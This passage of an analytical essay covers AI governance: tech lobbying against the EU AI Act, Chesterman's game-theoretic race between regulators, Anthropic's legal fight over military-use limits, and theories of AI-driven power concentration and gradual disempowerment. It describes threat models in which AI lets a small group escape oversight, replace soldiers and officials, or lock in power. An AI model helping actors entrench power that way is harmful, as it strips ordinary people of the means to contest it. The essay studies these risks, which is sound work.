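Technology companies and their associations spend about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, over 50 percent more than four years earlier. Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025) takes the figure from an analysis of the EU's lobbying register by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group. Meta spent the most, at €10 million. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025. That is about three every working day. AI was the most common subject, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025), but the spending covers every EU law that affects technology firms.

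The American government applied pressure too. Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive" regulation of AI in February 2025, and President Trump later threatened tariffs on countries whose technology rules harmed American companies. Some of this pressure concerned laws other than the AI Act. In August, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to work against the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

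On July 3, 2025, the heads of 46 European companies, including Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral and the chip-machine maker ASML, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* notes that most of the lobbying against the Act had until then come from large American firms.

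Before the letter, on June 5, Poland had suggested a pause and the Czech Republic had asked for a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission said the same month that it might pause the Act if the tools companies needed to comply were late. The Commission refused a general grace period in July and was still denying plans for a pause in late October, but it proposed one three weeks later.

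Campaigners have tried to trace the industry's influence on the wording of the law. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's proposals with the companies' lobbying papers. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) finds that seven of the eight main changes closely matched what the industry wanted. Several of the eight concern data protection rather than the AI Act, and the comparison uses the proposals, which Parliament and the Council later amended.

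The final law gave the industry some of what it had asked for:

- DigitalEurope, a trade association, and the CCIA, which also lobbies for preemption in the United States, wanted the high-risk duties to start at least a year after the relevant standards or guidance were ready. They got a delay, but with fixed dates, so slow work on the standards will not automatically extend it.
- Google wanted companies to be able to process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, to detect bias in any AI system and not only in high-risk ones. The final law allows this under strict conditions.
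- DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the compulsory registration of AI systems. A company may decide for itself that its hiring software, for example, poses no significant risk and so escapes the high-risk duties, and the public register lets outsiders see that it has done so. The Commission proposed to drop registration in these cases, but the final law keeps it in a simpler form.

A match between a request and a law does not show that the request caused the law. The campaigners themselves attribute one of the data protection changes mainly to insurers. DigitalEurope (2026) rejects being described as a voice for Big Tech. It has 120 corporate members in industries from health care to energy, and each has one vote and pays the same fee. That is a fair reply about whom the association represents, but it does not show that its lobbying had no effect.

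### Other reasons for the delay

The Commission's official reason for the postponement is that the standards were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the high-risk rules. This reason was at least partly real. The law firm Freshfields agrees that the standards would not have been ready by August 2026, and before the 46 executives wrote their letter, the Commission had already named late compliance tools as a possible reason for a pause. If the duties had started on time, a careful company might have spent heavily on the wrong tests.

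Late standards, however, do not explain why the Omnibus weakened the duty to train staff or permanently removed machinery from most of the Act's scope. The machinery change followed lobbying by Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. If so, it is evidence that a government influenced the law on behalf of an established national industry, not that anyone used power gained from AI.

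Small firms also had a reasonable complaint. Habeck warned in 2023 that very large companies could cope with the Act while firms like Aleph Alpha might struggle. The Omnibus extends some of the concessions for small firms to medium-sized ones, and the same concern seems to be why it relaxed the duty to train staff. But the postponement applies to companies of every size, so concern for small firms cannot explain why Google and Microsoft also got an extra 16 months.

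The remaining explanation is the fear of falling behind economically, which the EU's institutions expressed openly. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the Omnibus as part of a plan to make Europe more competitive. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the bill through Parliament, told the chamber that it had to become easier to build technology companies in Europe and keep them there. Governments may hold this fear sincerely while companies encourage it, so the lobbying and the fear are compatible explanations.

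The EU probably postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because the standards were unfinished, and pressure from European industry helps to explain the permanent cuts. American companies and the Trump administration wanted a delay, but the EU had good reason to grant one regardless of their wishes.

### Why countries may undercut each other

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argues that fear of losing business to other countries is one of three obstacles to governing AI. He wrote *The Tragedy of AI Governance* for Just Security while the AI Act was still a draft.

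The first obstacle he identifies is that power has moved from governments and universities to companies. Academic institutions released most machine learning models in 2014, but by 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models. In 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. About 70 percent of people who earn doctorates in AI now go into industry, compared with 20 percent two decades earlier. This movement of graduates adds to the companies' advantage in expertise that Ball described.

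Governments' fear of driving innovation elsewhere is the second obstacle. It creates a collective action problem between states, like the one Olson described between citizens. Suppose that countries A and B have the same safety rule, which is worth 4 units to each of them. If only one relaxes its rule, investment worth 6 units moves there from the other:

| | B keeps its rule | B relaxes its rule |
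|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its rule** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| **A relaxes its rule** | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A does better by relaxing its rule whatever B does. It gets 6 instead of 4 if B keeps its rule, and 0 instead of −2 if B relaxes. B faces the same choice, so both relax and get 0, although each would have got 4 if both had kept their rules. Neither gains any investment, since a company has no reason to move between two countries with equally lax rules.

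The result holds only if the investment is worth more than the rule. Suppose only 1 unit of investment would move. If the other country kept its rule, a country would get 4 by keeping its own and 1 by relaxing it. If the other country relaxed, it would get 3 by keeping its rule and 0 by relaxing it. Both countries would therefore keep their rules.

A large market can reduce the amount of investment a regulator puts at risk. Like California's SB 1047, the AI Act applies regardless of where a company has its offices, so a company could escape it only by giving up its European customers. If it earned €2 billion a year in Europe and compliance cost €100 million, leaving would make no financial sense. In a small country where it earned €20 million, the same cost would drive it out. Altman's quick retreat in 2023 fits this reasoning, as does Chesterman's observation that small states usually have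 to follow rules made elsewhere. Chesterman thought the EU and China were large or single-minded enough to impose tough controls.

But another government can change these calculations. Suppose hardly any investment would move, but the United States threatens a tariff that would cost A 5 units if it keeps its rule. Keeping the rule is now worth −1, so A will relax it even though no company has threatened to leave. The EU's size gives it some protection, because it can threaten tariffs of its own. But Europe depends on foreign companies for its core AI infrastructure, as economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026). This dependence makes a dispute with the United States more dangerous.

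The Omnibus postponed the duties on uses such as hiring and credit scoring but left the duties on general-purpose models in force. This does not fit a simple race to attract AI developers, because the duties on models might influence where a developer builds its laboratories, while the duties on uses are tied to the place of use. A bank that lends to Europeans, for example, cannot avoid European rules by moving abroad.

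The 46 executives raised a different worry, writing that the rules threatened the ability of all industries to use AI "at the scale required by global competition". A European manufacturer that has to follow strict rules at home may lose sales to a foreign rival that can adopt AI faster. Governments could undercut each other with looser rules for this reason too, even if no company moved. As in Colorado, the law burdened many ordinary employers and so drew opposition from far beyond the AI industry.

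The usual solution to a race of this kind is an agreement that binds everyone. The AI Act provides one for the EU's 27 member states, since none of them can attract companies by repealing it alone. Chesterman's third obstacle is that no comparable agreement exists between the EU, the United States and China. He has proposed an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, but he admits that AI is harder to define than nuclear energy and that dangerous uses may be cheaper to develop and easier to hide. International bodies also make little provision for companies as members, although companies control the technology. Governments founded the nuclear agency when Hiroshima was still a recent memory, and AI has caused nothing comparable.

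Chesterman concludes that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it. Unless somebody changes their incentives, he expects no serious regulation until there is a crisis. The Omnibus suggests he was a little too hopeful about the EU, which was large enough to impose strict rules but did not keep to its own timetable. He was still right that the EU could act, because much of the Act is now in force.

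### What is still in force

The law firm CMS reports that the Act's original bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Since that day, chatbots have had to tell people they are talking to a machine, and deepfakes have had to carry a label. The postponement therefore gave frontier developers, whose growing power worries people most, little relief from the duties written specifically for them.

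People who apply for jobs or loans lost more. Until December 2027, an employer in Europe can use AI to rank applicants without the Act's main protections, and the exemption for existing systems will leave some applicants without them for longer. David Collingridge, whom Chesterman cites, argued about half a century ago that a technology is easy to control when it is new and its harms are unknown, but that control has become slow and expensive by the time the harms are clear. More companies will depend on unregulated hiring software in 2027 than in 2026, and they will have more reason to oppose the Act's duties as the new deadline approaches.

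Colorado also postponed its act before repealing it. The EU has not repealed its high-risk duties, and the fixed dates make it harder to delay them again quietly. If the EU postpones them again even though the standards are ready, the case that industry can block the rules will be much stronger. Slow administration could again be the cause if the standards are still unfinished.

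## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War

In California, Colorado and Brussels, governments tried to restrict AI and companies pushed back. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, instead demanded that Anthropic lift its own limits on military uses of its Claude models. When Anthropic refused, the administration tried to cut it off from the whole federal government and every military contractor. Most remedies for the circularity problem rely on governments to restrain powerful companies, and this case raises the worry that a government able to restrain them may be gathering too much power itself.

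### The two uses Anthropic refused

Most of this history comes from the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person. That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

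The company's chief executive gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but he wrote that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, and thought they might prove critical to national defence. But he considered current models too unreliable for this use, and wrote that without proper oversight such weapons could not be trusted to show the judgment of trained troops.

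Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise Hegseth would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation meant to keep saboteurs out of military technology. He might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since Hegseth would be treating the company as a danger but its product as essential. That objection is only partly fair, because a department that badly needs a product has more reason to fear a supplier who might withhold it.

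### The measures against the company

Anthropic refused on February 26. President Trump and Hegseth announced their response on social media the next day, and a formal letter followed on March 4. Hegseth designated the company under two laws, so the courts have had four measures to consider.

| Measure | What it ordered | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's technology | Judge Lin has blocked it |
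| Hegseth's order | No military contractor may do any business with Anthropic | Judge Lin has blocked it |
| Designation under a 2010 law | No Anthropic products in purchases for national security systems | Judge Lin has struck it down |
| Designation under a 2018 law | No Claude in the department's information systems, including through contractors | In force after a 2–1 appeal ruling |

The lost $200 million contract hardly mattered to Anthropic, which raised about 400 times as much in its share sale that November. But Anthropic estimated that the wider measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred alarmed business customers contacted it. Before the ban, a senior official had promised to "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand like this", according to Scientific American.

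### Who should decide

The department argues that elected governments should decide how the military uses lawful tools. As MeriTalk reported, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Unlike a president, Amodei is not accountable to voters, and soldiers may die if software refuses a task halfway through an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a company remaining a supplier while reserving control over lawful uses.

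Two episodes had worried officials. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this inquiry to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Even so, a commander could reasonably not want an operation to depend on getting Anthropic's approval in real time.

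Anthropic agrees that the military makes military decisions, but argues that some uses of AI threaten the checks on government itself. Surveillance can expose a government's opponents before they organise, and autonomous weapons could carry out orders that soldiers might refuse. Amodei had called for guardrails against "AI-enabled totalitarianism" within democracies in an essay that January.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. If that was true, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the department very little, and the dispute was mostly about principle. But Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by mass surveillance. Amodei says buying records in bulk is legal, so a promise to obey the law would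 not rule it out.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but its limits on the use of Claude were contract terms that gave it much less power than that. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so it might never have found out if the department had broken the terms. It also could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it.

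### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court within 17 days and ruled against the government on August 27. The government's whole rationale was contained in a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after the social media posts. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids.

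The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25. The majority interpreted the 2018 law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic cannot change a model the department already has, but it trains each new version, and the department cannot use an old one indefinitely. The judges cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). They also found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered only subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to obey the secretary or risk the same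 label.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law, which is narrower, and it reviewed only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain. A dispute over contract terms can explain why a department stops buying a product, but not why the federal housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army could not use it to write advertisements. The courts do disagree about motive. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view, because he demanded a contract term and not silence, while Michael's memo supports Lin's.

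On October 13 Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. The petition was still pending when he wrote on November 20, and the department has meanwhile stopped using Claude.

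### Stead and Hobbs's definition

Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, two researchers on AI governance, call the dispute a "warning shot". Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. In their definition, AI-driven power concentration is extreme if it meets three conditions:

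1. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire the power.
2. They use it to "severely disempower a majority of people".
3. Their position becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

The dispute meets the first condition only in part. Stead and Hobbs include taking control of AI systems through policy, force or coercion, and using the Defense Production Act to obtain an unrestricted Claude would have qualified. Hegseth did not carry out that threat, and the department has no monopoly on advanced models. The second condition requires that the department used Claude to disempower a majority of people, and there is no sign of this in the court record. The third condition clearly fails, since Anthropic sued the government, won most of one case and then held the share sale described earlier while one designation was still in force.

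The two uses that Anthropic refused matter most for the second and third conditions. Stead and Hobbs list mass surveillance among the means of political disempowerment. They also point out that rulers have always depended on generals, officials and soldiers, who could refuse to cooperate, and that AI could end this dependence. Both uses could therefore make a later concentration of power hard to reverse, whatever the department intended.

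But the definition also gives the department some support. One of Stead and Hobbs's examples is an actor that controls AI that governments depend on and uses that control to dictate terms, which is close to what Hegseth accused Anthropic of doing. They also worry that company leaders could use loyal AI systems to escape the control of their boards and senior executives.

The third condition is hard to use because once nobody can reverse a concentration of power, it is too late to act. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to look for earlier signs, such as a government that no longer obeys court orders.

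### Moving power instead of reducing it

Giving the state more power over AI companies may shift concentrated power to the government without reducing it. A safety advocate might welcome the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend dangerous models and still worry about who would hold it. If Lin is right, an administration has already used a national security law to punish an AI company for what it said.

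The wording Congress chooses for such a power makes a large difference. Anthropic won under the 2010 law, which requires an "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, but lost under the 2018 law, which the D.C. Circuit reads as requiring no bad motive. On that reading, a secretary might be able to designate almost any developer that trains its models to refuse certain requests. A narrow definition, an independent assessment and a right to be heard before the decision would make such a power harder to abuse. The 2010 law's rules called for the department's intelligence under secretary to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

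The alternative is to leave companies strong enough to refuse the government. They would then act as a check on its power, but nobody elected them and they could stop whenever they liked. Anthropic chose its two limits without consulting voters, and on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum it dropped its earlier commitment to pause dangerous development.

Competition makes this check weaker still. Suppose four companies could supply the department, and each has an even chance of refusing a particular use:

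One possible supplier: chance that the department gets nothing = 50%

Four possible suppliers: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

If fear of being treated like Anthropic cut each company's chance of refusing to 20 percent, and the four decided independently, all of them would refuse in only 1 of 625 cases. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions would not be independent. Still, the example shows why a single dominant developer could restrain a government far better than four competing ones, though it would also be a much greater concentration of private power.

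### Which checks worked

The courts did the most, stopping three of the four measures, and the first order came quickly enough to spare Anthropic most of the damage. They protected the company from punishment but did not restore its limits, and Lin stressed that the department may choose any supplier it likes. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the 2018 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict. Neither consideration covers the people whom the government might watch.

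Competitors undercut Anthropic as suppliers but supported it in court. Amodei recalls in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. He had called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff, and later apologised for the message's tone. Technology trade associations, including the CCIA, filed briefs supporting Anthropic, and the CCIA's *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026) continued that support after the appeal ruling. As with lobbying and pausing, the difference lies in what a company risks by acting alone. It risks little by filing a brief, but if it refused a contract, the work would probably go to a rival.

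Retired military officers and 149 former judges also filed briefs, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Lin cited a brief from 38 people who work on AI as evidence that the ban was discouraging open debate. That gave employees some influence on the case, but there is no sign that they changed their employers' contracts.

The rest of the executive branch was less hostile to Anthropic than the Pentagon was. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and Lin noted news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes the administration as not in full agreement about the company.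 These divisions may have softened the president's order, but they did not change the department's position.

Congress did the least. The 2010 law required Hegseth to notify congressional committees and explain why milder measures would not work. He left that explanation out of his letters, and the committees did not ask for it. Congress could best address both sides' complaints. If it restricted the purchase of Americans' records, for instance, elected politicians would have set the limit, as the department says they should, and the limit would bind the department whichever company supplied the model.

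## What changes if AI replaces most workers

One of Anthropic's worries about autonomous weapons was that they would carry out orders soldiers might refuse. The last version of the circularity problem applies this worry to all workers. It is the prediction that ordinary politics will lose control of AI once governments and companies no longer need most people's labour. No country has been in that position, so the argument starts from why rulers made concessions to ordinary people in the past.

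### Why elites shared power

In 1831 the British prime minister, Earl Grey, asked Parliament to let more people vote, though he said nobody opposed universal suffrage more than he did. "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow," he said. Britain had gone through two decades of riots, and he wanted to prevent a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that fear of revolution explains most extensions of the vote to poorer men in nineteenth-century Europe.

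Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites gave away votes instead of money because nobody would have believed a promise to keep paying. A frightened elite might tax itself heavily this year, but it could stop once the crowds went home. A vote lets the poor majority set taxes in later years too, even when there is no crowd.

In an invented example, a revolt would be worth 50 units to the poor, and the elite can hand over at most 10 units a year. Over ten years, starting with a year of unrest, the poor could expect:

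With the vote: 10 × 10 = 100

With a promise, if unrest is likely in one later year in ten: 10 + 9 × 0.1 × 10 = 19

With a promise, if unrest is likely in eight later years in ten: 10 + 9 × 0.8 × 10 = 82

If unrest is rare, the poor would rather revolt than accept a promise worth 19, so the elite has to give them the vote. If unrest is frequent, the poor will accept the promise because the elite will have to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson use this odd result to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state but did not become a real democracy until 1919.

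The timing of the British reforms fits the theory. Riots in Hyde Park in July 1866 came shortly before the Reform Act of 1867, which nearly doubled the electorate. Taxes then rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* adds that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. But Acemoglu and Robinson accept that parties looking for new supporters, pressure from the middle class and a change in values also contributed, especially to votes for women.

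Rulers also routinely needed people for labour, taxes and military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance made states more responsive to their people. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights.

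In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite that faces no threat of revolt shares nothing. The model explains how people without a vote obtain one, and it assumes that nobody can withdraw the vote after granting it. It therefore doesn't show whether people who already have the vote would keep it, or would lose everything, once an automated army could put down any revolt.

### How each kind of leverage would weaken

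Kulveit and colleagues argue that two things keep the economy, culture and the state serving people. People deliberately influence these systems, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and the systems can't run without human work. They think people rarely notice how much this dependence protects them because it has always existed.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. General automation would mean AI that does nearly all work better or more cheaply than people, which leaves few others to move to. It would affect several kinds of leverage at once:

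| Role | What people can do now | What general automation would change |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Strike or resign | Employers could run more copies of an AI system |
| Consumers | Choose what to buy with their wages | Most people would have less to spend, so firms would serve other customers |
| Taxpayers | Withhold cooperation from a government that needs their taxes | AI companies would supply most of the revenue |
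| Soldiers and police | Refuse orders, or stand aside in a revolt | Autonomous weapons and surveillance would do much of their work |
| Officials and judges | Use discretion when they apply the law | AI systems would draft, interpret and apply it |
| Protesters | Make a country hard to govern | The state could predict unrest and stop it early |

AI could replace most workers without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to one that lets AI make them. Employing people also means paying minimum wages and payroll taxes and following safety rules, while AI systems have few equivalent costs. If young people expect a machine to take a job, they stop training for it, which makes it harder for employers to keep hiring people to do it.

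A small group could also do much more without anyone else's consent. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of projects this large have always had to persuade all those people that the work is at least acceptable.

Culture would change for a similar reason. Ideologies spread through people, so one that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, a harmful ideology could last much longer. Lindblom's worry that business teaches citizens what to want would also become more serious, because the same companies would supply both the news and the AI adviser that explains it.

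A state that replaces most workers with AI is usually compared to a rentier state, which lives mainly on oil or other income that needs little work from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that rentier governments can buy the loyalty of the army and leading families, and that people who pay no taxes take less part in politics. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, takes the comparison too far by claiming that most Saudis and Omanis live in abject poverty. Many oil states provide generously for their citizens while allowing them little say in government, and a rich automated country might do the same.

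These changes would reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on influencing policy, as in the Medici circle, and public opinion. Even an attempt to repair the damage could create a new weakness. Suppose a household pays $20,000 a year in taxes and receives $10,000 in benefits. After automation it pays nothing, and the government gives it $40,000 from a tax on AI companies. The household is better off, but if its relations with the government break down, the government loses no revenue from it, while the household could lose everything it lives on. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would have to rely on the state to keep the economy working for them just as they were losing influence over it.

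### Elections that no longer decide much

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described elections that continue but decide very little. She does not expect a country like the United States to take away anyone's vote. Parties would choose their candidates with the help of AI systems from large technology companies, and the systems would favour candidates who approve of those companies. Few people would have jobs, so candidates would compete to offer the best state handouts. Voters would accept this because they were getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group would decide foreign policy, investment and what the public reads.

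This is close to the captured democracy in Acemoglu and Robinson's later model of de facto power, except that Hadshar's oligarchs, unlike the landowners in that model, do not need workers.

Almost everybody would lose from such an outcome, including most people who are powerful today, so they ought to unite against it. Hadshar gives several reasons why they might not. Events may move too fast for institutions built for human speeds, a war or mass unemployment may distract people, some members of the present elite may grow so rich that they stop resisting, and people may be unable to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent shift in power. These reasons are plausible, but they give little idea of how likely resistance is to fail. The fight over data centers shows that people can notice one part of the AI boom and organise against it quickly.

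Hadshar's forecast depends on AI that can eventually do most or all human work. If AI never improved beyond its level in December 2025, when she gave the interview, she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory explains more exactly why a government might neglect people it does not need. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set it out in a 2003 book, and *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of University of Chicago lecture slides, gives a simple version. The selectorate is everyone with some chance of helping choose the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy this is roughly a majority of voters, while in a military regime it may be a few generals and colonels.

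Leaders can reward their supporters with private payments or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water. Suppose a country has 1,000 people, a selectorate of 500, and a budget of 1,000 units. A public good costs 100 units and is worth 1 unit to each person.

| | Leader needs 250 supporters | Leader needs 20 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the public good to each supporter | 1 | 1 |
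| Value to each supporter of sharing out the 100 units instead | 0.4 | 5 |
| Does the leader provide the public good? | Yes | No |
| What each supporter needs to stay loyal | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Leader's total spending | 550 | 56 |
| Left for the leader | 450 | 944 |
| What everyone else gets | 1 each | Nothing |

The 2.8 units are what each member of the selectorate could expect from a rival, so the leader has to match them. The rival would provide the public good, worth 1 unit to each person, and share the remaining 900 units among new supporters. Nobody knows in advance who those supporters will be, so each of the 500 members of the selectorate expects 900 ÷ 500 = 1.8 units on average. A leader with 250 supporters spends least by providing the public good and paying each supporter 1.8 units. A leader with 20 spends least by paying each of them 2.8 units and leaving the other 980 people with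 nothing. In this model, a leader provides the good only if it costs fewer units than the leader has supporters, which here means having more than 100 supporters.

If AI did the work of soldiers, police and officials, a dictator who had needed the support of 250 people might need only 20. In a democracy, however, the law sets the size of the coalition a leader needs at about half the voters, whatever they earn. Automation would shrink that number only if elections had already stopped deciding who holds power. Selectorate theory can therefore explain what might follow from Hadshar's scenario, but it gives no separate reason to expect that scenario.

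The evidence for the theory is mixed. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) used data on 108 countries from 1972 to 1994 to study oil income and foreign aid, which reach a government without much work by its citizens. It examined their effect on the freedoms people need to organise, such as civil liberties and access to information. In regimes with the smallest coalitions and growing unrest, extra oil income or aid worth 10 percent of the economy reduced those freedoms modestly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation over five years. In regimes with large coalitions, it had no significant effect.

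In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone re-estimated the original book's main results with a different statistical method, and the most important ones disappeared. The apparent effect of coalition size came partly from its overlap with democracy in general. The theory's founders accepted the criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size still predicts public goods. The political scientists Arena and Nicoletti object on more theoretical grounds, finding that the theory predicts public goods in inclusive countries only with some peculiar modelling choices, and that leaders there may prefer benefits for particular groups. It is hard to dispute that rulers look after those they need, but the exact dividing line is unreliable.

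### A race between concentration and reaction

An informal simulation posted on an internet forum is meant to calculate when the chance to intervene will end. The forum automatically rejected the post under a rule against AI-written work, so the simulation deserves more caution than a published model, though the post states its assumptions.

The simulation sets two processes against each other. The leading AI companies' share of power grows with their technical lead, their share of the market and the value of the work their systems take over. Meanwhile, visible unemployment alarms the public after about 1.5 years, and the alarm produces laws about 2.5 years later. The companies also use their growing power to weaken those laws, which the post calls elite capture:

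Effective response = strength of the laws × (1 − capture)

If the laws had a strength of 80 out of 100 and capture were 90 percent, the effective response would be 80 × 0.1 = 8.

Under the simulation's standard assumptions, the chance to intervene ends around 2027. The companies reach 60 percent of all power, the crisis point, in about 2031, 2038 or 2041, depending on how fast AI displaces workers. The effective response at that point is below 8 percent in every case.

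The two delays, which total four years, probably matter less than they seem to. If delay were the main obstacle, a society that had until 2041 should respond much better than one that had only until 2031. Slower displacement would also postpone the alarm, but a fixed four-year lag should do less harm when everything else takes longer. The response is equally weak in all three cases, so the capture term must be producing most of the result.

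That term is also the least well supported, as the author admits. The author estimated it from the growth of lobbying budgets, such as OpenAI's, which rose sevenfold between 2023 and 2024. Budgets don't measure what companies get for their spending. AI super PACs did badly in close races in 2026, and California began to strengthen its AI rules after the Hugging Face break-in. The simulation can't represent this kind of backlash, because capture in it only increases until it reaches a ceiling.

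Other choices push the result in the same direction. The simulation treats the leading companies as almost a single bloc, ignores possible energy shortages and assumes smooth exponential growth. The post argues at length that people will recognize the danger just as they lose the power to strike, but its description of the reaction side doesn't include strikes. Its dates are best read as what follows from pessimistic assumptions about lobbying.

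### Do votes depend on wages?

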